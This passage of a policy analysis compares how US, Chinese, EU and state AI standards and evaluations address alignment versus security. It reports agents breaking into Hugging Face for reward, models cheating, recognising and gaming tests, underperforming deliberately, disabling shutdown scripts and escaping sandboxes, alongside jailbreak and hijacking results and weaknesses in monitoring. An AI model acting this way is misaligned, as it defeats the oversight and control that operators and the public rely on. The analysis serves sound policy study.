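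CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report tests they ran at Anthropic. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, although the result fits the pattern CAISI found in the earlier model. As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

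### Which results depend on an adversary

| What CAISI tested | Safety property | Would it matter for a model from any country? |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agents | Adversarial robustness | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and refusals | Misuse safeguards | Yes |
| Hacking ability | A dangerous capability | Yes, especially with open weights |
| Communist Party narratives | Political slant | Only in a more general form |
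| Lag, cost and adoption | None | No, these describe competition |

Most of the security results would matter to a customer with no interest in geopolitics. CAISI has tested American models for hijacking since it was the AI Safety Institute, and NIST calls hijacking one of its key areas of focus. A national-security mandate has therefore produced tests that protect ordinary users.

In its political test, CAISI asks models questions on sensitive subjects and measures the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that their answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% when it was prompted in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would therefore have made the model look far less censored than it is for Chinese speakers.

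Any user should care whether a model slants its answers to serve someone else, a property close to alignment. CAISI's political test checks for this with a list of Communist Party talking points, which would not reveal a slant towards the developer's products or an American administration's claims. CAISI's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't include the political test, so the part of its work most specific to China has become less prominent as the focus has shifted to hacking.

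Congress has continued to focus on where models come from. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Ordinary evaluations miss hidden behaviour in American models as well as Chinese ones.

A private company's tests found a problem that CAISI's list does not cover. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating instructions and cheating to reach correct answers, in an exercise separate from its hacking tests. Nobody had hijacked or jailbroken the model, so the finding concerns its own conduct, which would be just as worrying in an American model.

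### Why conduct is harder to test

UK AISI has gone further in this direction by testing whether models can copy themselves, whether they hide their abilities by deliberately underperforming, and whether they sabotage safety research. The first test measures a capability, as hacking tests do, while the other two measure conduct.

Testing whether a model can do something takes less evidence than testing whether it reliably behaves well. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, which was enough to show that it could. But a model that was honest in only nine runs out of ten would be alarming, and rarer misconduct is harder to detect. If an agent misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks, a tester who watches 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to watch about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. A company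 that runs the agent on a million tasks should expect about 1,000 incidents.

That calculation also assumes the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went within months from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them almost as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro described one scenario in its reasoning as probably fictional. Recognizing a test affects capability results less, because a working exploit demonstrates a model's ability either way. It could still make a safeguards test misleading in either direction. A model might refuse a request it would otherwise fulfill because it identifies a likely test, or comply with one it would otherwise refuse because it treats the scenario as harmless.

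CAISI, an office of about 30 people, has practical reasons to prefer hacking benchmarks, which need fewer runs and leave less room for dispute. But the British institute has faced the same difficulties, so they don't explain why CAISI has published so little about conduct.

### The July incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were capable hackers, but no outside attacker had sent them. They appear to have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward, so this was a failure of alignment. It was also a failure of control for as long as people could not stop them.

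Describing the incident as a hacking problem is also reasonable, because agents with the same aims but less skill would have failed to get in. Skill determines how much damage a misaligned agent can do, so a government that measures hacking ability learns something about how bad such an incident could be, but nothing about how likely one is.

In August the US government finalised the voluntary testing framework that grew out of Order 14409. It has not published the text, but reports describe a focus on hacking ability. Trump had already built the order around a hacking benchmark in June, a month before the incident in which agents misbehaved, so the focus doesn't appear to be a response to it. A fair criticism is that the plan seems to have changed little after the incident, though this is uncertain while the text is secret.

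The framework would have been poorly suited to preventing the incident. Officials could have inferred from a high hacking score that OpenAI's agents were able to break into another company, but not that they would do so unasked. Timing is also a problem, because the framework is meant to give the government access shortly before a release, and these agents caused the damage while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

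### Guidance on uninstructed agents

A second official document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), deals with conduct much more directly. NIST's CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, issued it in October. Townsend (2026) summarised its ten voluntary practices under a blunter title, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

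The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI is the administration's term for AI) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's written or implied limits. If an attacker hijacked the agent or planted a backdoor in it, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they do not count these attacks as the primary cause of a control incident. This definition separates an agent's own conduct from an adversary's more sharply than any of the presidential orders did.

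The document also separates control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target an information system. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's systems without being told to. But an agent that made unauthorised payments or moved machinery it wasn't supposed to touch would cause a control incident without any hacking.

Several of the practices assume that an agent may work against its operator:

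- Give agents access only to what their task requires, and limit their communication with one another so that they can't coordinate without permission.
- Watch for ways in which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.
- Restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes frequently.
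- Build ways to stop an agent quickly, and rehearse using them.

Two security agencies co-wrote this, which is evidence that such agencies look beyond foreign attackers. Some of the interest also predates the July incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 400 people that led to a report covering malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse. NIST traces that work to Trump's AI Action Plan.

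The October guidance is voluntary, and its ten practices cover preparing for, detecting, stopping and reporting misbehaviour, not training agents to behave well in the first place. Like NIST's January notice, it would probably not cover an agent that only gave slanted advice, unless the operator had set a limit against that. The guidance doesn't treat a failure of conduct as a matter of hacking ability, but the testing framework apparently does, and only the framework lets the government examine the models themselves.

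### What each programme would catch

The case of the agent that sends confidential contracts to an outside server is a useful test of these programmes, because the same leak could have any of four causes.

| Why the agent sent the files | CAISI's published tests | August framework, as reported | UK AISI's conduct tests | October practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with its training | Unlikely | No | Only if a test happened to set off the trigger | Could block the transfer |
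| A web page told it to | Good chance | No | Not their purpose | Could block the transfer |
| Its user asked it to | Unlikely | No | Not their purpose | Could block it if permissions were tight |
| It pursued a goal of its own | Unlikely | No | Best chance, but far from certain | Could block it, and would count as a control incident |

CAISI's tests would be best at catching attacks from a malicious web page, since its hijacking test hides instructions in ordinary office material and checks whether the agent follows them. CAISI also has a mandate to look for backdoors in adversaries' models, but its published results for DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 don't report any. Its safeguards tests would probably miss a dishonest user who writes "please send these contracts to this address", because they use requests about hacking and biology, and this one sounds like office work.

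UK AISI's tests are the most likely to reveal an agent with its own goal, but they concentrate on dramatic behaviour such as sabotage. An agent that broke a confidentiality rule by moving files to a faster machine to meet a deadline might pass all of them. To detect this, testers would need to create a conflict between a deadline and a confidentiality rule, and run the test many times.

The hacking benchmark doesn't help with any of the four. The company had already given the agent access to the folder and a way to send messages, so even a model with a hacking score of zero could leak every contract without breaking into anything. An approved list of network addresses, one of the October practices, would stop the leak whatever the cause, provided the outside server wasn't on it.

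## What do the American and Chinese plans for AI standards ask for?

The American and Chinese governments both treat technical standards as something to compete over, and both have published plans for gaining influence over them. If a security framing makes alignment less of a priority, these plans should show it. The American plans mostly concern attackers or don't specify the cause of harm, and the one that mentions unintended goals treats them as a security problem. But China's main framework has listed loss of human control over AI as a risk since 2024, alongside political content and foreign export controls.

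### The American plans

In May 2023 the Biden White House published a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies, including AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. The White House warned that strategic competitors were using standards to serve their military industries and autocratic aims, and proposed research funding, training, open procedures and more American participation in standards committees. The strategy hardly covers what an AI standard should require, because it addresses the danger that a rival's delegates will write the rules.

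NIST followed in July 2024 with a plan for global engagement on AI standards (AI 100-5). NIST sorted possible topics by how urgently people needed a standard and whether the science could support one. The topics it judged ready included vocabulary, test methods, labels showing where digital content came from, security, privacy and incident response. Alignment had no entry of its own. Sorting by scientific readiness would push alignment down the list regardless of motive, since there is no agreed test for it.

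NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide, has the widest scope. It describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, from reliability to fairness, and covers harm from any cause. It has no separate entry for a system that pursues the wrong goal, but it asks organisations to have ways to override or switch off a system whose results don't match its intended use. That would help with the agent that leaks contracts, whether a hacker or the agent's own goal was responsible. An independent online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists the framework's coverage of "rogue agents" as "None". This seems too harsh because the framework asks for a way to switch systems off, although it sets no test for finding such an agent before it does damage.

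AI 800-1, NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, has the narrowest threat model. A developer following it would identify how someone could deliberately use a model to cause harm, measure that risk, protect the model from theft, and release it only with the risk under control. Accidents and unintended goals are out of scope. The AI Safety Institute wrote both drafts, in July 2024 and January 2025, before "safety" was removed from its name. A document can therefore consider only malicious people because of the problem it was written to address, without reflecting a shift from safety to security.

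NIST took up the problem of unintended AI goals through its security work. Its January 2026 notice on agents treats misaligned objectives as one more way for an agent to damage systems. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI through what it calls "control overlays". According to the online guide, overlays for generative AI and agents were expected in the second half of 2026. A "control" here is a protective measure, such as limiting which files an account can open. It does not directly control an AI's goals, but it would limit the damage from a misaligned agent.

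| American document | Properties named | Assumed source of harm | Goals nobody intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards strategy, 2023 | Hardly any | Rival states in standards bodies | Absent |
| Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Reliability, safety, security, transparency, explainability, privacy, fairness | Any | No separate entry, but a way to switch the system off |
| AI 100-5, 2024 | Security, privacy and transparency, plus test methods | Any | No separate entry |
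| AI 800-1, drafts of 2024 and 2025 | Misuse safeguards, weight security | Malicious users and thieves | Out of scope |
| Notice on agents, January 2026 | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems | Attackers and the agent itself | A security flaw |

Other recent NIST drafts don't change this picture much. The Cyber AI Profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, NIST hopes the profile will help organisations build on their existing cybersecurity programmes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a more general draft, released in August, with a four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI tests. A company could use it to test for misaligned behaviour or how well a chatbot handles refunds.

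### A revision without a date

The AI Action Plan ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework. In May 2026 the online guide had found no timetable for a draft, and in August, more than a year after the plan, NIST's website listed the revised version only as "in progress". The 2023 text therefore remains current, with a notice above it about the required removals.

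The deletions would directly affect a part of the framework that asks organisations to involve people of varied backgrounds in looking for risks. It is hard to predict how much else NIST would remove. It could keep "Fair, with harmful bias managed", one of the seven characteristics, while removing the vocabulary of diversity programmes, or it could remove much more.

None of the three subjects has much to do with foreign adversaries. The White House presented the plan as a way to win a race, but these instructions came from a domestic argument about politics and bias. The instructions don't address alignment either. National security therefore would not explain every property missing from the new framework.

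### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. The full Chinese title of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) uses *anquan* twice, and translators at Georgetown University translated the first as "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety".

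The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which works under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is responsible for the standard. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has "safety" in its title, promises equal emphasis on "development and security", and warns of threats to "ideological security". The Chinese text uses the same word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". The change a British minister made to the institute's name to announce a new direction, replacing "safety" with "security", would therefore not be visible in Chinese.

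An English reader therefore learns little from which of the two words appears in a translated title. The hazards on the list are a better guide, though the name of one is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", for AI. In ordinary use, the term can mean that a machine malfunctions or that people lose control of it.

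TC260 has used the phrase "loss of control" for at least three things. In its first framework, the phrase describes what may happen to AI in cars or power networks after an outside attack. In its second, it describes knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons reaching extremists. Both frameworks also warn of an AI that tries to take power from humans, and only this sense is close to what alignment researchers mean by loss of control. Counting how often the phrase appears would therefore overstate Chinese policy's concern with runaway AI.

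### Ideology, foreign chips and runaway AI on one list

The first framework, from September 2024, lists the Chinese government's three main worries together as risks. AI-generated content may threaten ideological security. "Certain countries" may use export restrictions to cut China off from chips, software and tools. AI may one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

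The third worry got the least attention. It came last under ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. Under the matching technical measures, developers were to filter their data to prevent discrimination and equip AI in critical sectors with emergency controls. Those controls might help stop a runaway system, but none of the measures addressed self-copying or the pursuit of power. By contrast, the measures on foreign supplies required developers to consider where their chips, software and data came from and to track flaws in them.

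Version 2.0 came a year later. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found nearly thirty risks in it, with much more detail on weapons, jobs and open-weight models. The section on loss of control had also grown. It now began with a sudden and unexpected "leap" in AI's intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 put human control first and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

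SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a new scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A system's level depends on how it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. None of these criteria depends on whether anybody is attacking the system, so a powerful, widely used model could face stricter safeguards even without an adversary. However, the scale doesn't assess the model's goals.

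TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) moved unintended behaviour much closer to the front of its list of risks. One of the first risks it lists is that a model has had too little alignment in training to absorb safety rules. Two items later, it lists models that break rules to finish a task, gain access without permission, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 counts these as defects of the model itself, separate from attacks in which somebody alters the weights or plants a backdoor.

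A box in the text explains the change by citing reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of an isolated environment into a real outside system to improve their scores. The last example closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, though the box doesn't name either company. In two years, a speculative item at the end of a list had become a defect with examples, much as one would expect if officials act on demonstrated risks.

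The same chapter still lists older worries, including attackers who get a model to produce illegal information, a category that in China includes banned political speech, and countries that cut off supplies through export controls. Loss of control remains a concern under the security framing, but it isn't the top priority. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control, so a government preoccupied with political security has its own reason to care.

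### What Chinese developers have to test

The frameworks are not binding. Interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow. Priorities are clearer in the rules that companies must meet, which, according to Sheehan and Singer, have focused mainly on politically sensitive content.

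A 2024 TC260 document, the forerunner of the generative AI standard, told companies how to assess their models before registering public chatbots with the internet regulator. They needed at least 2,000 test questions covering politically forbidden content, discrimination and other harms, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The document also told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for any of these. The full standard took effect in November 2025. The Georgetown translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

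China's rules for agents come closer to addressing how AI systems behave. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and saying that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities. A TC260 report on threats from agents proposed eight new standards. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, found that the TC260 report dealt mostly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The TC260 report also included limits on autonomy and ways for people to step in.

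Loss of control still seems to rank low in practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gives it medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a standard on responding to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly. When version 3.0 of the framework came out, an official from the internet regulator said China still lacked regular testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China's national radio). The first two usually involve an adversary, and guardrails mainly restrain users. The official did not include deceiving evaluators among the gaps, although the framework had just listed it.

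This matters more in China than it might elsewhere because Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. If so, they will do little alignment work that the standards don't require. This gap may already be showing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a May 2026 headline from Concordia's risk monitoring that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. But the headline alone doesn't separate Chinese models from others, so we can't tell from it whether Chinese standards are the cause.

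### Who sits on the committee

The vice-chairs of TC260's AI safety group include officials from the national computer emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that tests the security of information technology. If the people who write a standard favour the dangers they know, these officials should favour ordinary cybersecurity risks. But the group's chair, Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, asked it at its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Membership alone doesn't show how much influence each person has over the drafts.

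Another Chinese committee for AI standards, SC 42, has different priorities. SESEC (2026) found that both of its new priorities concern applications, with more emphasis on making AI profitable for industry. The national guidelines for AI standards, which the industry ministry and three other agencies issued in 2024, have a similar economic purpose. They aim for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. Safety and governance is one of the seven areas they cover, and others include basic technology, products and industrial uses. A reader who looked only at TC260 would overestimate how much of China's standards work concerns safety of any kind.

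### A warning against "over-securitisation"

Official Chinese language about AI grew stronger in November 2026. The country's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system, according to the news site ifeng. The announcement leaves open which safety properties the standards will measure.

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, went further in an article titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. This plainly describes misalignment, a risk that doesn't depend on a foreign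 enemy.

In the same essay, Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of over-securitising AI, imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations, and asks governments to oppose stretching national security to cover everything in AI. Qing Yuan plainly means the United States, but the criticism also fits China, whose framework connects AI with ideological security. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, had warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

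In terms of securitization theory, the essay both objects to securitization and engages in it. It rejects treating the nation as the thing under threat, at least when other nations do so, and treats humanity as the thing under threat instead. That would be a good argument for common standards on control of AI, but it also suits a country that wants other governments to lift their export controls. The essay is therefore better evidence of what the party is willing to say than of what its regulators will require.

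### Does rivalry change the text or only the authors?

Much of the open competition is over who writes the standards. The 2023 American strategy aims to put more Americans on standards committees, and CAISI's mandate includes US dominance of international standards. China's 2024 guidelines set a target of taking part in developing more than 20 international standards. A government could meet any of these aims without changing which safety properties the standards cover.

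The American and Chinese texts have a surprising amount in common. TC260's first framework warns that AI could greatly reduce what non-experts need to know to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that cyber weapons could automatically find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets. Biden's Order 14110 had used almost the same phrases eleven months earlier, and the Chinese drafters had very likely read it. An expert quoted by China Daily described version 2.0 of the framework as a further alignment with international norms. The American practices of October 2026 also resemble version 3.0, which may mean that China has influenced the United States too, or only that both sets of drafters had studied the same incident.

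Researchers from both countries also work on a shared agenda. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, includes Zhou Bowen, who chairs China's AI safety standards group, and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. They took part as individuals, so the report doesn't commit either government to anything, but through this work Zhou knows what American alignment researchers consider important.

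The American and Chinese plans differ most where the two countries' politics differ. The White House wants NIST to remove references to misinformation from its framework, while Chinese regulators want to keep false and forbidden content out of models. Commercial interests may also have influenced the details. Version 3.0 criticises closed models, the kind that leading American companies sell, because outsiders can't easily audit their safety mechanisms. It also criticises open-weight models, where Chinese companies are strong, because users can remove the safety mechanisms. Both criticisms are sound, but CAISI's published tests put much more emphasis on the second.

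Rivalry therefore seems to affect who writes the standards more than their content on alignment. This comparison is limited, though, because most of these texts are voluntary frameworks, and listing a risk takes little effort. Rivalry could have quite different effects in a struggle over which tests become compulsory.

### The case that rivalry speeds up standards

A government that fears that a rival will write the standard first has a reason to produce drafts quickly and fund the research behind them. NIST has a project meant to speed up the early stages of writing standards. Its staff write a "zero draft", gather public comments and then give the text to a standards body as a starting point. In July 2026 NIST published a zero draft with templates for the public documentation of AI systems. Better documentation is useful whatever the motive, and it could help an investigator explain a leak.

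China has moved faster. Within four months of its first framework, TC260 had drafted an outline of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, it was recruiting organisations to write a standard on risk levels. In May 2026, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards on AI safety, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese frameworks to become binding rules much sooner than NIST's would.

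It's less clear that rivalry caused the speed. The United States feels the rivalry at least as strongly, yet NIST did not finish revising one framework in the time TC260 took to publish three. China's domestic system explains the difference better, since TC260 answers to a powerful regulator and has released each version during the same annual cybersecurity week.

Setting standards quickly also favours requirements that are easy to check, such as labelling AI-generated content, which TC260 standards already cover. Sheehan and Singer note that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere and that China's testing for frontier risks lags behind America's. Faster standard-setting may therefore leave standards for alignment further behind the rest for a while, even if no one has decided that alignment matters less.

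### The case that rivalry splits them

Qing Yuan argues that global standards already take years to negotiate and that distrust makes this worse. Countries don't accept one another's audits of algorithms or ways of grading risk. They also disagree about how to report software flaws, and Qing Yuan blames this for delays in 2026, when a defect in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries. The essay doesn't name the model or the companies, so the story is hard to check, but the mechanism is plausible because a company that finds a flaw may have to report it to one government before it can warn customers elsewhere.

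Separate institutions could deepen the divide between American and Chinese standards. Version 3.0 of the Chinese framework proposes that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026, help coordinate technical standards. CAISI's mandate suggests that the United States would prefer to work through bodies it can dominate. Developers who sell in both markets would then face two sets of tests, and smaller countries would have to choose which results to trust.

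The two countries' standards are already almost completely split on political content. A Chinese chatbot has to avoid answers that challenge the party's positions, and CAISI counts agreement with those positions as a defect, so one model giving the same answers in both countries could hardly satisfy both governments. For control and robustness, the same tests could work in both countries. A bank in Shanghai and a hospital in Chicago would both want to know whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email, or copies itself to another server when someone tries to turn it off. Rivalry mainly threatens each country's willingness to accept the other's results on these tests.

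## What do rules written for public safety ask for?

The hypothesis assumes that rules written to protect the public give alignment more weight than security documents do. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models and recent laws in California, New York and Illinois partly support this. All treat a model's escape from human control as a danger, even if no attacker is involved. But they are much less specific about how to test for it, and the EU's rules for ordinary AI products barely address alignment.

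### AI as a product

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends European product-safety law to AI. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must show that their systems meet certain requirements before selling them, much as makers of lifts or medical devices must. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because of what people use them for. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.

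The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to:

- manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the tool's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse
- check the training data for bias
- keep technical records and give employers instructions
- let a person oversee the tool, override its rankings and stop it
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

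Robustness here includes resilience to faults and errors, which can occur without an attacker. Cybersecurity covers poisoned training data, tampering with the model, and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

These duties would catch a simple form of misalignment, though they don't mention alignment. If the tool learned to predict which applicants past managers had liked, instead of which ones would do the job well, the checks on accuracy or bias would probably show the provider that it was pursuing the wrong goal. The duties are less suited to an agent that works around its overseers. The Act requires providers to build in a way to stop the system, but it doesn't specifically require a test of whether the system would resist. The office agent that leaks contracts would probably not count as high-risk.

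The Act also excludes any system sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion covers every requirement, including those on robustness and cybersecurity. An army's targeting software therefore needs no human override under the Act, though other laws may require one. If a police force used the same software for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the exclusion doesn't show that EU lawmakers thought military systems needed less care.

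### Waiting for the standards

The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, which included risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, but not alignment. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025.

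The EU then postponed the high-risk requirements because lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending law was in force by 29 July 2026. The law moved the start date for uses such as hiring and lending from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

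Although the amendments were partly a retreat, they also banned more kinds of AI, gave companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and strengthened the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. But providers of hiring tools won't have to meet the high-risk requirements until 16 months later than planned. The Commission had presented the package as a way to simplify digital regulation. Cost and missing standards can therefore weaken public-safety rules, so weak requirements in an American security document don't by themselves show that the security framing weakened them.

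### The code for advanced models

The EU addresses alignment much more directly in its rules for general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives providers one way to meet these duties. Independent experts led the drafting of the part on severe risks, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed it would apply to only about 5–15 companies.

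As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its summary, a provider must always assess four risks:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, or "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

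Under this definition, loss of control can happen without an attacker, since its possible causes include misalignment and power-seeking. Providers must also consider a model's *propensities*, or tendencies, as sources of risk. The code's examples include discriminatory bias, unreliability, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems.

For each risk, the provider follows these steps:

1. Write scenarios for how the harm could happen.
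2. Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria set in advance and a safety margin.
5. If it is not, add protections or withhold, restrict or recall the model, then assess it again.

The fourth step makes alignment less important than the list of risks suggests. Providers must define their risk levels by what a model can do, but they can choose whether to also consider what it tends to do. A company could set a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself to another server without setting one for how often it tries to do so. The tests also have to cover "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which arguably lets a provider test only capabilities. The focus on capabilities is understandable, since they are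 easier to measure.

Other parts of the code make alignment harder to ignore. Testers must guard against models that deliberately underperform. The provider must describe the model's propensities to the AI Office and explain how the model should behave, including which principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. Without a written account of intended behaviour, nobody can measure whether a model departs from it. The provider must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than the score.

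The code gives providers unusually short deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A model copying its own weights out of secure storage counts as a breach. An incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day deadline, whether or not a person had told the agents to do it. The provider would then have to investigate the cause.

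On weight security, the code calls for less protection against foreign governments than Trump's AI Action Plan does, and more against the model itself. The Action Plan called for some data centres to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The code requires providers to plan, at a minimum, for insiders and for non-state attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, which is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. Its definition of insiders includes AI models that might steal their own weights or sabotage training.

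### Three state laws with one set of definitions

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that all three laws use the same core template.

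Illinois and California justify their rules on public safety grounds. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the sponsor describes the law as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". California's legislature cited dangers from both "malicious uses and malfunctions".

The laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that Biden's Order 14110 also used. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a *catastrophic risk* as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model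 does one of three things:

- It provides expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The third item needs no attacker, and the second concerns the model's own conduct more than misuse. A cyberattack that an agent carried out alone would count, whether or not anyone had told the agent to do it, but the same attack might not count if a criminal closely directed every stage, because a human was supervising. This wording suggests that the law's drafters were not thinking mainly of foreign hackers.

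The same three laws define a *critical safety incident*, which developers must report, as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring

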